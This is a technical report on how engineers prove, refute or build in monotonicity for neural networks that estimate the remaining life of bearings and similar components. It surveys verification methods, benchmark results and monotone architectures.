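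A verifier can recognise some false alarms by running the network on the pair of inputs that seems to violate monotonicity, but this doesn't prove that the network is monotone. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* shows that making better use of the dependencies between the network's runs on different inputs makes the bounds more precise.

That 2024 paper compares up to 50 runs at once on image classifiers, and its method was more precise than both rival methods in every setting tested. If tighter bounds still leave a false alarm, the verifier has to check separate cases.

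### A wider range leaves more units undecided

In the second toy network, each of the two units is either on or off, which gives four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Slope (hours per unit of damage) | Damage where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −20 | Below 0.4 |
| On | Off | −70 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| On | On | −20 | Above 0.6 |
| Off | On | +30 | Nowhere |

The only harmful case would require damage to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible, so the verifier can discard it and complete the proof. Two units give only four cases, but the number doubles with each added unit, so ten units give 1,024 and n units give 2ⁿ.

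The difficulty comes from these cases. As Sälzer and Lange point out, once the state of every ReLU unit is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the number of ReLU units stays below some fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

A verifier needs to split only on units whose state can change within the input range. In the first toy network, with load at 0.5 and damage between 0.4 and 0.6, the sum d+u never exceeds 1.1. The unit switches on at 1.6, so it stays off and the verifier doesn't need to split on it. Over the full range of damage and load, the sum runs from 0 to 2, so the unit can be on or off.

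Wider ranges also loosen the bounds. Over the full square, 100 − 60d lies between 40 and 100, and the last term lies between 0 and 32. Adding these gives an upper bound of 132 hours, although the estimate never exceeds 100. The bound is too high because it combines the value of one term at no damage with the value of the other at maximum damage. In a deeper network, such loose bounds feed into the next layer and leave more of its units undecided, which loosens the bounds further.

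Katz and colleagues measured how quickly the work can grow. For one of the collision-avoidance networks and one input point, they proved that no change of up to a given size in the inputs would alter the network's advice:

| Largest change allowed | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the proof (seconds) | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

Checking a tenfold wider range took about 2,400 times as long. Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, so this growth in time is more informative than the times themselves. Refuting a property can be quicker than proving it. At another point, the program found a counterexample within 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove that there was none within 0.025.

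#### What this means for the Collins networks

The Collins networks have at least 400 inputs and 60,000 weights, but the number of weights doesn't determine the number of ReLU units, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position. A first layer with 32 filters, like the one in the MathWorks example, would have 1,280 units if each filter produced one output at each of 40 time steps. Two copies would have 2,560, before any later layers. Liu and colleagues considered an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 on/off variables. Most units may be fixed on or off over a narrow input range, but far fewer will be over the whole operational design domain.

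The number of inputs also matters because the number of linear pieces grows with it, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses. A network with three inputs and 100 units in one hidden layer has at most 166,751 pieces, which a computer can check one by one. With 400 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of unit states can occur. The paper proves that, under a standard conjecture, no method can do substantially better in the worst case than going through the pieces.

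The number of inputs also limits methods that avoid unit states, but in a different way. Polo-Molina and colleagues evaluate the network's slopes at chosen points and calculate how far around each point the slopes are guaranteed to keep their sign. The resulting balls have to cover the entire input range. With 400 inputs, even a grid with two values per input has about 10¹²⁰ points.

These counts don't predict running time, because one good bound can settle an enormous number of pieces at once. How often that happens depends on the margin by which the property holds. If the second toy network began with −60d instead of −20d, its estimate would fall by at least 60 hours per unit of damage. The crude bound could then be off by 50 and still show that the estimate falls, so the verifier wouldn't have to split the problem into cases.

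Capped training labels often leave a remaining-life estimate nearly flat for healthy components, so even a slightly loose bound cannot rule out a rise. The estimate may also actually rise a little there, in which case no proof exists. Allowing rises of up to a few minutes or hours can help with both problems, but a verifier that works only with slopes cannot use this tolerance directly, because a small positive slope over a long distance may add up to a large rise.

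### Most of the permitted box is unrealistic

The remaining difficulty, which a faster computer would not solve, is that a box includes every window whose readings stay within their limits, including unrealistic ones. In one such window, vibration energy jumps between its lowest and highest permitted values at each of 40 time steps. A bearing that wears gradually under steady load would not produce these readings.

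Windows of this kind make up nearly all of the box. Suppose that, in realistic operation, vibration energy changes by at most a tenth of its permitted range from one time step to the next. If we picked the 40 values independently and at random, each value after the first would have at most a one-in-five chance of being close enough to the one before it. Even for a single indicator, the chance that all 39 steps stay within this limit is below one in 10²⁷.

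A proof of monotonicity over the whole box also covers the realistic windows. If the verifier instead returns a counterexample, it may be a pair of windows that could never occur in practice. Such a pair shows that the network is not monotone over the whole box, but leaves open whether it is monotone where it will be used. Engineers can exclude the region containing the pair and run the verifier again, though the next counterexample may be just as unrealistic.

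They can also add realistic limits to the permitted range from the start. A limit on the change between consecutive readings is linear, so verifiers normally accept it. Other relationships are harder to express as constraints. Two indicators may be related through a product, as with the crest factor, or through machine physics that nobody has expressed as a formula. Froese, Grillo and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Recorded windows provide points near that surface, but not an equation for it.

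Knowing the exact surface on which realistic windows lie would raise another problem. The monotonicity requirement compares a window with one in which some readings are higher and the rest are equal. If the surface is thin and curved, the second window will often fall off it. Restricting the requirement to realistic windows might then leave very few pairs to compare, and an estimator could pass because the requirement barely constrains it. Some unrealistic windows are useful because they isolate the effect of one indicator.

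Ignoring every window that a bearing cannot produce would also be a mistake, because a loose sensor cable could make the readings jump in ways that the bearing's vibration never does. Whether such jumps matter depends on whether another part of the system rejects faulty readings before they reach the network.

Athavale and colleagues faced a related problem with classifiers, where global robustness always fails near the boundary between two classes. They therefore counted a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network's confidence was high for at least one of them. A remaining-life estimator that outputs a single number of hours has no confidence score. Developers could train a second model to classify windows as realistic or unrealistic, but the proof would then depend on that classification, and any realistic window misclassified as unrealistic would go unchecked.

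## Which methods can prove or refute it over the whole range?

Methods for checking global monotonicity use either the network's slopes or pairs of inputs. A slope method computes how large the slope with respect to a damage indicator can get anywhere in the permitted range. A pair method tries to show that no two ordered windows have estimates in the wrong order, or to find two that do.

### Bounding the slope with a mixed-integer program

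In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope in an indicator is a sum of fixed numbers, one for each unit that is on. The largest slope therefore depends on which units can be on at the same time. Liu and colleagues express this as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each unit i gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let sᵢ be the weighted sum that enters the unit, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest values of this sum over the permitted range. Two constraints connect zᵢ to the input:

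sᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and sᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ).

The first constraint forces the sum to be zero or negative when zᵢ is 0, and the second forces it to be zero or positive when zᵢ is 1. The slope is Σ aᵢwᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ is the unit's weight on the indicator and aᵢ is the weight on its output. A solver maximises this slope over all permitted windows. If the maximum is zero or negative, the property holds for that indicator. If it is positive, the solver returns a window where the slope is positive, and raising the indicator slightly from there normally gives a counterexample.

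The second toy network from the previous section shows how a solver reaches a proof. Its estimate is 100 − 20d − 50·max(0, d−0.4) + 50·max(0, d−0.6), so its slope is −20 − 50z₁ + 50z₂.

1. The solver first lets z₁ and z₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. This gives an upper bound of about +13 hours per unit of damage, which isn't enough for a proof.
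2. It then fixes z₁ at 1. The slope is now at most −20.
3. It fixes z₁ at 0, which limits damage to 0.4. The bound is still +13, so the solver has to fix z₂ as well. Setting z₂ to 1 would require damage of at least 0.6, which is impossible here. Setting it to 0 gives a slope of −20.

Every case is now closed, and the largest slope is −20. The solver can often stop before it finds the exact maximum, because it keeps an upper bound on the slope as it works, and the proof is complete once this bound falls to zero.

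In Liu and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, verifying a network with 100 units in its first layer took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine.

We can prove some networks monotone without a solver by multiplying the weights along each path from a damage indicator to the output. If no product is positive, the estimate cannot rise with damage. Some architectures guarantee monotonicity by restricting the signs of weights, as in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). But the path check rejects many monotone networks. It would reject the toy network above because of the +50 on its second unit. In one network that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had the wrong sign.

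The slope method can also handle the weaker requirement in which all 40 vibration readings in a window rise by the same amount. The relevant slope is then the sum of the 40 individual slopes. This sum is still linear in the variables zᵢ, so the method needs only one program instead of 40.

### Several hidden layers

With more than one hidden layer, the formula for the slope contains a product of on/off variables for each path through the network. A solver for linear programs can't handle products of variables, so the standard remedy is to add a new variable for each product. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths from each input. Liu and colleagues write that the solvers of 2020 would not finish on a network of this size within a time limit such as an hour.

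They therefore split a deep network into consecutive pairs of layers and verify each pair separately. If every pair's outputs rise with its inputs, the whole network's output does too. If the estimate should fall with damage, we can reverse the output's sign first. The largest networks they tried had three hidden layers, with 20 units in the middle one and up to 200 in each of the others.

The split makes the method feasible, but a monotone network can still fail the check. Suppose the first pair of layers converts damage into a health score, which falls as damage rises, and the second converts the health score into hours. The estimate correctly falls as damage rises. But after we reverse the sign of the output, both pairs have outputs that fall as their inputs rise, so both fail. A monotone network can also fail because the method checks the second pair over a box that contains all outputs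 of the first, and this box may include combinations that the first pair never produces.

Liu and colleagues deal with the false failures by training each pair to be monotone from the start. An estimator already trained by someone else, such as one of the Collins networks, was not trained this way. Liu and colleagues' datasets also had only two, four, five and eight inputs that needed a monotone effect. The dataset with eight had 276 inputs, and an extra layer compressed the other 268 to ten values before passing them to the rest of the network. In a bearing estimator, by contrast, several hundred of the inputs may be damage readings. Liu and colleagues leave large convolutional networks to future work.

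### Measuring how much of the range breaks the requirement

A single counterexample refutes global monotonicity, but it doesn't show whether monotonicity fails only in one small region or across the range. Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, use a mixed-integer solver to compute lower and upper bounds on the volume of the input space where monotonicity fails, which they call the "Non-Monotonic Space Coverage". Further iterations refine the analysis.

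The first toy network from the earlier sections, f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6), shows how such bounds can arise. Its faulty triangle covers 8 per cent of the square of damage and load values. Dividing the square into equal cells gives three groups: cells where the estimate falls throughout, cells where it rises throughout, and mixed cells. The share of cells where it rises throughout is a lower bound on the faulty share, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound.

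| Side of each cell | Number of cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 400 | 7% | 9% |

All the faulty cells in this map lie where load is above 0.6, so developers could restrict the toy estimator to loads up to 0.6 and prove monotonicity there. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample would not have shown them this limit.

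Vidot and colleagues applied their analysis to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. They call its inputs "mixed" because some are discrete, as the state of the runway might be if it were given as one of a few categories. A slope is not meaningful for such an input because no values lie between categories, so the method needs a formulation of monotonicity that also works for jumps. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) presents the same analysis and braking-distance case as support for certifying aircraft software.

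A small faulty share is reassuring only if volume is relevant to the estimator's use. The braking-distance network's permitted range may consist mostly of situations that an aircraft can encounter. But in a box of bearing windows, realistic windows can make up less than one part in 10²⁷, as the previous section calculated, so a faulty share of one in a billion could include all of them or none. The number of cells is also a problem with 400 inputs, because although a method can avoid splitting on inputs that make no difference, many of a bearing estimator's inputs do.

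### Certifying the slope from finitely many points

Polo-Molina and colleagues' method has to cover the range with balls around tested points. They calculate each ball's radius from a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the estimate falls by 6 hours per unit of damage at some point, and moving one unit of distance can change the slope by at most 20. The slope must then remain negative within 6/20 = 0.3 of that point. In general, the radius is the size of the slope at the tested point divided by L.

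The LipVor algorithm checks for gaps by dividing the range into cells, each containing everything closer to one tested point than to any other. If the ball around each point extends beyond the farthest corner of its cell, the range is covered and the proof is complete. Otherwise, LipVor adds an uncovered corner as a new point and checks again. It mostly picks corners near points with large balls, because the new ball is likely to be large too. Occasionally it picks a corner near a small ball, where the slope is close to zero and a counterexample is more likely.

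One of the two test cases is a network that predicts the temperature along a rod whose ends are heated steadily. The temperature should rise with time everywhere. The network has two inputs, position and time, and 10 hidden units. LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700 iterations, it had found 36 counterexamples and certified 66.2 per cent of the range. The researchers then trained the network further on those counterexamples, and LipVor certified the new version after 581 iterations.

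The second network scores job applicants from four test results, and a higher result on any test should raise the score. It has two hidden layers of five units, and LipVor certified it after 423 iterations. The rod network took more iterations with half as many inputs, mainly because its slopes change much faster. The bound on L was 0.91 for the applicant network, compared with 17.58 for the original rod network, so the balls could be much larger.

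That advantage does not last as the number of inputs grows. Polo-Molina and colleagues prove that the number of points LipVor needs is at most

(2(aL + ε) / (√π·ε))ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1),

where n is the number of inputs, a is the length of the range's longest side, and ε is the smallest slope that still counts as a pass. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, so Γ(3) = 2 and Γ(6) = 120. With a = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.91, the formula gives these limits:

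| Number of inputs | Largest number of points LipVor could need |
|---|---|
| 2 | 130 |
| 4 | about 34,000 |
| 10 | about 4 trillion |

These are worst cases, and the job-applicant network needed only about one eightieth of its limit. But the exponent is the number of inputs, so with 400 inputs even a billionfold reduction would make little difference. Depth is a separate problem, because the method's bound on L multiplies together the sizes of the layers' weight matrices and squares most of them. Adding a layer whose matrix has size 3 makes the main term nine times larger and shrinks the balls accordingly.

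LipVor is also unsuitable for the Collins estimators because they are ReLU networks. It needs slopes that change gradually, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L exists. Polo-Molina and colleagues designed LipVor for networks with smooth units. Liu and colleagues extend the mixed-integer method to such networks in an appendix, although Polo-Molina and colleagues say that method cannot handle them. The extension bounds each unit's changing slope with a series of steps. Each step needs its own on/off variable, so the program becomes larger.

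### Joining two copies of the network

The other approach compares the estimates for two windows directly. A verifier can do this with self-composition, introduced in the previous section. Let x be a window and let s be the non-negative increases in its damage indicators. One copy of the estimator computes f(x), another computes f(x+s), and a final step subtracts f(x) from f(x+s). The estimator is monotone if this difference is never positive for any x and s that keep both windows within the permitted range.

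A tolerance is easy to add to this form. If engineers allow the estimate to rise by up to two hours, the verifier must show that the difference never exceeds two hours. The combined network also handles discrete inputs and smooth units if the verifier supports them.

Most current verifiers bound the difference using bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. Separate limits for the two runs can cause false alarms, as the previous section showed, but a verifier can avoid many of these by recording which uncertainties the runs share. One way is to use a zonotope, which represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1.

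Return to the toy network f at a load of 0.5, where its ReLU unit stays off. Let the first window's damage be 0.45 + 0.05e₁, which covers 0.4 to 0.5, and let the increase in damage be 0.05 + 0.05e₂, which covers 0 to 0.1. The two estimates are

f(x) = 73 − 3e₁ and f(x+s) = 70 − 3e₁ − 3e₂.

Subtracting gives −3 − 3e₂, since e₁ cancels. The difference therefore lies between −6 and 0 hours, which proves monotonicity for these windows.

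When a ReLU unit could be either on or off, the verifier adds a new unknown to cover its approximation error, and these errors accumulate through the layers. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification contest, uses zonotopes that track relations between several inputs and networks, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

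#### A file format for properties of several runs

The contest's standard format, VNN-LIB, describes conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Version 1.0 could not apply one network twice, so a user checking monotonicity had to build both copies into the network file.

The LinearizeNN benchmark needed a similar workaround because its property related a network's output to its input, which the format did not support. An added connection carried the input values through to the output, so the verifier would treat them as outputs too.

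Roy, Antony and colleagues released VNN-LIB 2.0 in May 2026. It has a formal grammar and strict types, and supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. A user can now supply the estimator once and write the order of the two windows and the order of their estimates as formulas. This makes monotonicity easier to state, but the verifier still has to analyse both runs of the estimator. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the contest's regular track provided a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when a specification contained constructs they didn't support.

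#### Monotonicity in the NN4Sys benchmark

NN4Sys provides evidence that verifiers can prove such properties for trained networks of realistic size. Nine of its eleven networks, four for database queries and five for video streams, have the pairwise monotonicity specifications mentioned earlier, along with limits on prediction error. The other two locate records in a database and have only error limits. He et al. used a similar pairwise specification and fed any counterexamples back into their network's training.

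The NN4Sys networks have between 33,000 and 37 million weights and up to 308 inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation tool that won the contest, proved all 194 instances in the benchmark. The published results don't separate monotonicity from error limits, but α,β-CROWN must have proved the monotonicity instances because it proved every instance. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121, while N2v, NNV, SuperSimple and nnenum each proved fewer than 40.

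These proofs show that a large number of weights doesn't by itself prevent a proof about pairs of inputs. They don't show that global monotonicity can be proved for networks of that size, because each specification covers only certain input intervals. Even a very large network can be almost linear over a narrow interval.

### Searching for counterexamples

A search can refute monotonicity without formal proof tools. The simplest method picks a random window, raises some of its damage indicators and runs the network on both versions. In the toy network with the faulty triangle, 8 per cent of points have a rising slope, so 50 random points have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the faulty region covered only a millionth of the range, even a million random points would miss it more than a third of the time.

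Guided searches use the network to decide where to look. Projected gradient descent starts from an input and repeatedly calculates and makes the small change that would bring the output closest to a violation, while staying inside the permitted range. For monotonicity, the search can adjust both windows at once to make f(x+s) − f(x) as large as possible. It may still miss a violation by stopping at a point where every small change makes the difference smaller.

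According to Polo-Molina and colleagues, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) train a decision tree to imitate the network. They then use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for possible counterexamples in the tree. A tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, so a solver can search it much more easily than a large network. But the tree only approximates the network, so a violation in the tree may not exist in the network. Running the network on the suspect pair of inputs shows whether it does.

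The reverse error is more serious, because the network may violate monotonicity where the tree does not, and the solver will then find nothing. Polo-Molina and colleagues point out that the method therefore isn't guaranteed to find a counterexample, and is inconclusive if the network is monotone.

A search can easily miss a violation, as the 2026 contest shows. Its SoundnessBench networks contain counterexamples that their designers made hard to find by projected gradient descent. The properties tested are unrelated to monotonicity, but a search for monotonicity violations faces the same difficulty. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches in this way and then tries bound propagation, found no counterexamples in the 60 instances, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45.

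### Fifty refutations on collision-avoidance networks

The 2026 contest also included a benchmark devoted to monotonicity, monotonic_acasxu. It uses 31 networks from the ACAS Xu family, the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their verifier. In the family's standard benchmark, each network has five inputs, five outputs and six layers. The monotonicity benchmark has 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, and provides its specifications only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

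All 50 properties were false. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and NNV each found a counterexample to every property, and CORA found counterexamples to 47. The contest report doesn't state which inputs should have a monotone effect, or over what ranges, because the organisers had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark from its proposers. The networks may have serious faults, or the specifications may require a trend that a good collision-avoidance system shouldn't follow everywhere.

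The results show that current tools can quickly refute a property of this form. The benchmark contained no network that satisfied the property, so the results don't show whether the tools could have proved it. A tool can refute monotonicity by finding one bad pair, but to prove it, the tool has to rule out bad pairs across the whole range, including where its bounds are loosest.

A second new benchmark based on the same family, isomorphic_acasxu, has the same number of instances and the same total time limit, but most of its properties are true. The contest report does not describe this benchmark either, so the properties may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The gaps between the tools were nevertheless much wider when they had to produce proofs:

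| Tool | monotonic_acasxu: refuted | isomorphic_acasxu: refuted | isomorphic_acasxu: proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| CORA | 47 | 4 | 28 |

The SAT ReLU benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because its designer knows every answer in advance. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, the kind of logic puzzle behind the previous section's hardness results, as networks with one hidden layer. Half of the puzzles have a solution, which serves as a counterexample. NNV and N2v found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs, so their success at refutation was a poor guide to their ability to prove. Four other tools solved all 100 instances, which shows that existing methods can complete the proofs.

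The ACAS Xu results are even harder to extend to bearing estimators because those estimators can have many more inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so a verifier can make progress by cutting the input range into smaller boxes, and even ten intervals per input produce only 100,000 boxes. For a Collins network, which has hundreds of inputs, the verifier has to rely mainly on splitting ReLU units instead.

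Whole-range proofs succeed on small networks. In the contest's cersyve benchmark, tools check whether each network satisfies safety conditions everywhere in the state space of a control system. The networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The conditions concern a single run of the network, so monotonicity would be harder to prove on networks of the same size.

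## Can a model be built or trained so that it is monotone?

Developers who have not yet trained their estimator can avoid searching for a proof by choosing an architecture that is monotone over the whole input range for every possible setting of its weights. Or they can keep an ordinary network and penalise violations of monotonicity during training. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that developers usually apply such penalties to samples from the dataset, so the effect may not carry over to inputs that look different.

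### Restricting the signs of the weights

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to constrain the signs of the weights. In the first layer, every weight on a damage indicator must be zero or negative. In all later layers, every weight must be zero or positive. A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so extra damage can only lower the first layer's outputs or leave them unchanged, and the same then holds for each later layer and for the estimate. First-layer weights on load can have either sign, because the requirement applies only between windows with equal load.

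With ordinary ReLU units, this rule severely limits the shapes a network can learn. The estimate has to be convex, so as damage grows it can fall steeply at first and then level off, but it can't start gently and steepen. Developers could instead have the network compute a damage score and subtract it from a constant, but then the estimate can only steepen. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) use the curve x³ to demonstrate the problem, because it bends downward below zero and upward above it. Going from 2 hidden units to 32 barely improved a sign-constrained ReLU network's fit to this curve.

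They solve this by using three types of unit in each layer. The first is the ReLU. The second is its mirror image, min(0, z), which lets negative values through and replaces positive ones with zero. The third follows its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. None of the three falls as its input rises, so the sign argument still works, and together they let the curve bend both upward and downward. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range with at most as many layers as there are inputs, which could mean 400 layers for a window of 400 readings. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough for any number of inputs, and that the third type of unit is unnecessary if ReLUs and their mirror images alternate from layer to layer.

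The second toy network from the earlier sections shows how the alternation works:

h(d) = 100 − 20d − 50·max(0, d−0.4) + 50·max(0, d−0.6).

The +50 breaks the sign rule, but the same function can also be written as

h(d) = 100 − 20d − 50·max(0, 0.2 + min(0, d−0.6)).

At d = 0.5, for example, both versions give 85 hours. We can check that the second version is monotone by working from the inside out. As damage rises, min(0, d−0.6) rises or stays level. This is still true after adding 0.2 and applying the ReLU, and multiplying by −50 turns any rise into a fall. The term −20d also falls, so the estimate cannot rise. The argument works for any nonnegative values in place of 20 and 50, and for any thresholds, so training can adjust all of them without losing the guarantee.

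Sign-constrained networks can be hard to train. Sartor and colleagues explain that if the starting values are badly chosen, all units may begin on a flat stretch, where training gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights. They propose a layer whose weights can take either sign. Positive weights multiply max(0, z), which rises with z, and negative weights multiply max(0, −z), which falls as z rises, so every term moves in the required direction whatever the sign of its weight.

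On small tabular datasets, guaranteeing monotonicity seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. A common test is predicting a car's fuel economy, which should fall as its weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise. The mean squared error was 7.34 for Sartor and colleagues' network and 8.37 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of 9.33, with a standard deviation of 3.22, for an unconstrained network. However, the datasets used by Sartor and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues had at most eight inputs with a required direction.

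### Limiting slopes and interpolating between stored values

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* obtains a guarantee without restricting signs. It starts with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and adds a linear term steep enough to outweigh any slope in the wrong direction. For an estimate that should fall with damage, the result is

f(x) = g(x) − λ · (sum of the damage indicators).

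The proof takes two lines:

1. The slope of g in any damage indicator is at most λ.
2. The linear term lowers that slope by exactly λ, so the slope of f is at most zero.

Training keeps g within its limit by rescaling the weights so that the product of the layers' weight norms never exceeds λ. Ordinary ReLU units work poorly under this limit because they are flat for negative inputs, which makes the network's slopes smaller than λ allows. The design instead uses units that sort small groups of values. The estimate can fall by at most 2λ per unit increase in any indicator, which makes it stable, but developers have to choose λ large enough to allow the steepest fall they expect. The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this design to select particle collisions in real time.

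A lattice is a table of estimates for the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. With two damage indicators, it might store 100 hours for low damage on both, 70 or 60 hours when only one is high, and 20 hours when both are. Raising either indicator moves the estimate from a higher stored value towards a lower one, so the lattice is monotone if neighbouring corners are in the right order. But *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) notes that a lattice over D inputs has 2ᴰ corners. That is far too many for a window of 400 readings. Deep lattice networks combine lattices with one-dimensional curves that first adjust each input. In the fuel-economy test, however, Sivaraman and colleagues measured an error of 13.34 for a deep lattice network, worse than for the unconstrained network.

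### Adapting these designs to time windows

Most of these designs are for fully connected networks, while the Collins estimators are convolutional. Runje and Shankaranarayana say that constraining the signs of the weights in each filter would make a convolutional layer monotone too, but they leave this to future work. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, the rescaling scheme that trained best in its tests would not work in convolutional networks.

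Sign constraints also rule out useful filters that detect a climb in vibration by subtracting an earlier reading from a later one. Such a filter needs weights of opposite signs, and its output falls when the earlier reading rises, so a sign-constrained layer can't contain it. Much of this loss comes from the strictest version of the monotonicity requirement, which by itself limits how far an estimate can respond to a climb.

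The weaker requirement, in which all 40 readings of an indicator rise by the same amount, is easier to build in. Developers can replace the 40 readings with the last one and the 39 changes between consecutive readings. Raising all the readings equally raises the last one and does not affect the changes, so a network that is monotone in the last readings meets this requirement. The changes can first pass through any convolutional network. With 20 indicators, 20 inputs need a constraint instead of 800. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe a general layout of this kind, in which an arbitrary network processes the unconstrained inputs before they join the constrained ones.

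A built-in guarantee also forces errors when an indicator only roughly follows damage, as with bearings whose vibration dips late in life. More training data will not remove these errors. Leaving out such indicators may also make the estimates less accurate. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) searched for good bearing indicators and found that those with higher monotonicity scores tended to predict remaining life less well. Developers can keep an informative but irregular indicator as an unconstrained input, but the guarantee then doesn't cover how the estimate responds to it.

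### Penalties in prognostic models

Prognostics researchers have often preferred penalties because noisy data can override them. In *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes*, Fu, Huh and Liu (2024) worked with simulated aircraft engines whose records don't show which of two parts failed. They grouped the training engines by the shape of their sensor histories, then trained one remaining-life network for each group and a classifier that estimates which group a new engine belongs to. The final estimate is an average of the networks' outputs, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

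Their penalty applies whenever the estimate's rate of change over time leaves a band around a chosen negative value. It therefore discourages both rises and very sudden falls. They considered a strict limit too restrictive, given the noise in the sensor data and the randomness of degradation. On the test engines, a stronger penalty made the estimate fall more consistently but increased the error:

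| Strength of the penalty | Root mean square error (cycles) | Share of steps on which the estimate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 79% |
| 4 | 60.8 | 88% |

Fu and colleagues recommend a penalty strength of about 0.5. The extra error came mainly from engines with more than 250 cycles left. Below 250 cycles, the penalised networks began to do better than the unpenalised one. Even with the strongest penalty, the estimate did not fall on about one step in eight. The weighted average is one possible cause. If the two networks output 50 and 100 cycles and the weight on the second grows from 20 to 40 per cent, the estimate rises from 60 to 70 although neither network's output has changed.

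Nieves Avendano, Vandermoortele and colleagues (2022), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach with Monotonic Constraints for Improved Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, applied the constraint to the training labels instead. Their health index for bearings runs from 1 (healthy) to 0 (fully degraded). For each recorded run, they labelled only the first and last few samples, trained a model on those, and used it to label the rest. They then replaced these labels with the closest curve that never rises over time, retrained the model, and repeated the procedure. Finally, they trained a second model to predict the finished index from vibration data, so that the index could be estimated for new bearings.

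The labels never rise, but the second model's predictions do. On several bearings the predicted index seemed to recover after the first damage or after the machine had stopped. The researchers therefore smoothed the index and gave the remaining-life model its lowest value so far as an extra input. They compared this model with two that did not take the index as an input. One of these trained on complete runs, and the other only on the part after the index showed that damage had begun. The average percentage errors were:

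| Bearings | Complete runs | Damaged phase only | Damaged phase plus health index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHM2012 | 800% | 872% | 715% |
| Smart Maintenance Living Lab | 557% | 210% | 214% |

Percentage errors get very large near failure, when a small error is many times the remaining life. On the Living Lab bearings, nearly all the improvement came from leaving out the healthy phase, and adding the index as an input didn't help. The index did help on PHM2012, which has only six training bearings. Nieves Avendano and colleagues suggest that the index is a useful input mainly when data are scarce.

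These two studies constrain how an estimate or health index changes over time, not how it responds to an indicator such as vibration, so even a perfect result would not show that it is monotone in that indicator.

The same limitation applies to several newer models, including some with guarantees. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) computes a rate of degradation and passes it through a function that never outputs a negative number, so the model's internal damage level cannot fall over time. The level would still never fall if the rate were 3 units per hour at low vibration and 1 at high vibration, but the bearing that vibrates more would appear healthier. *SAMS-Net* uses a monotone differential equation to construct a health indicator for composite structures, which the paper treats as a separate task from predicting remaining life. *A Multi-head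 Attention Fusion Network for Industrial Prognostics under Discrete Operational Conditions* (2026) relies on a penalty for each step where predicted degradation falls. Sartor and colleagues mention a 2023 remaining-life model by Sánchez, Costa and Couso as an application of monotone networks, but their tests use data on loans, cars, blogs, patients and reoffending.

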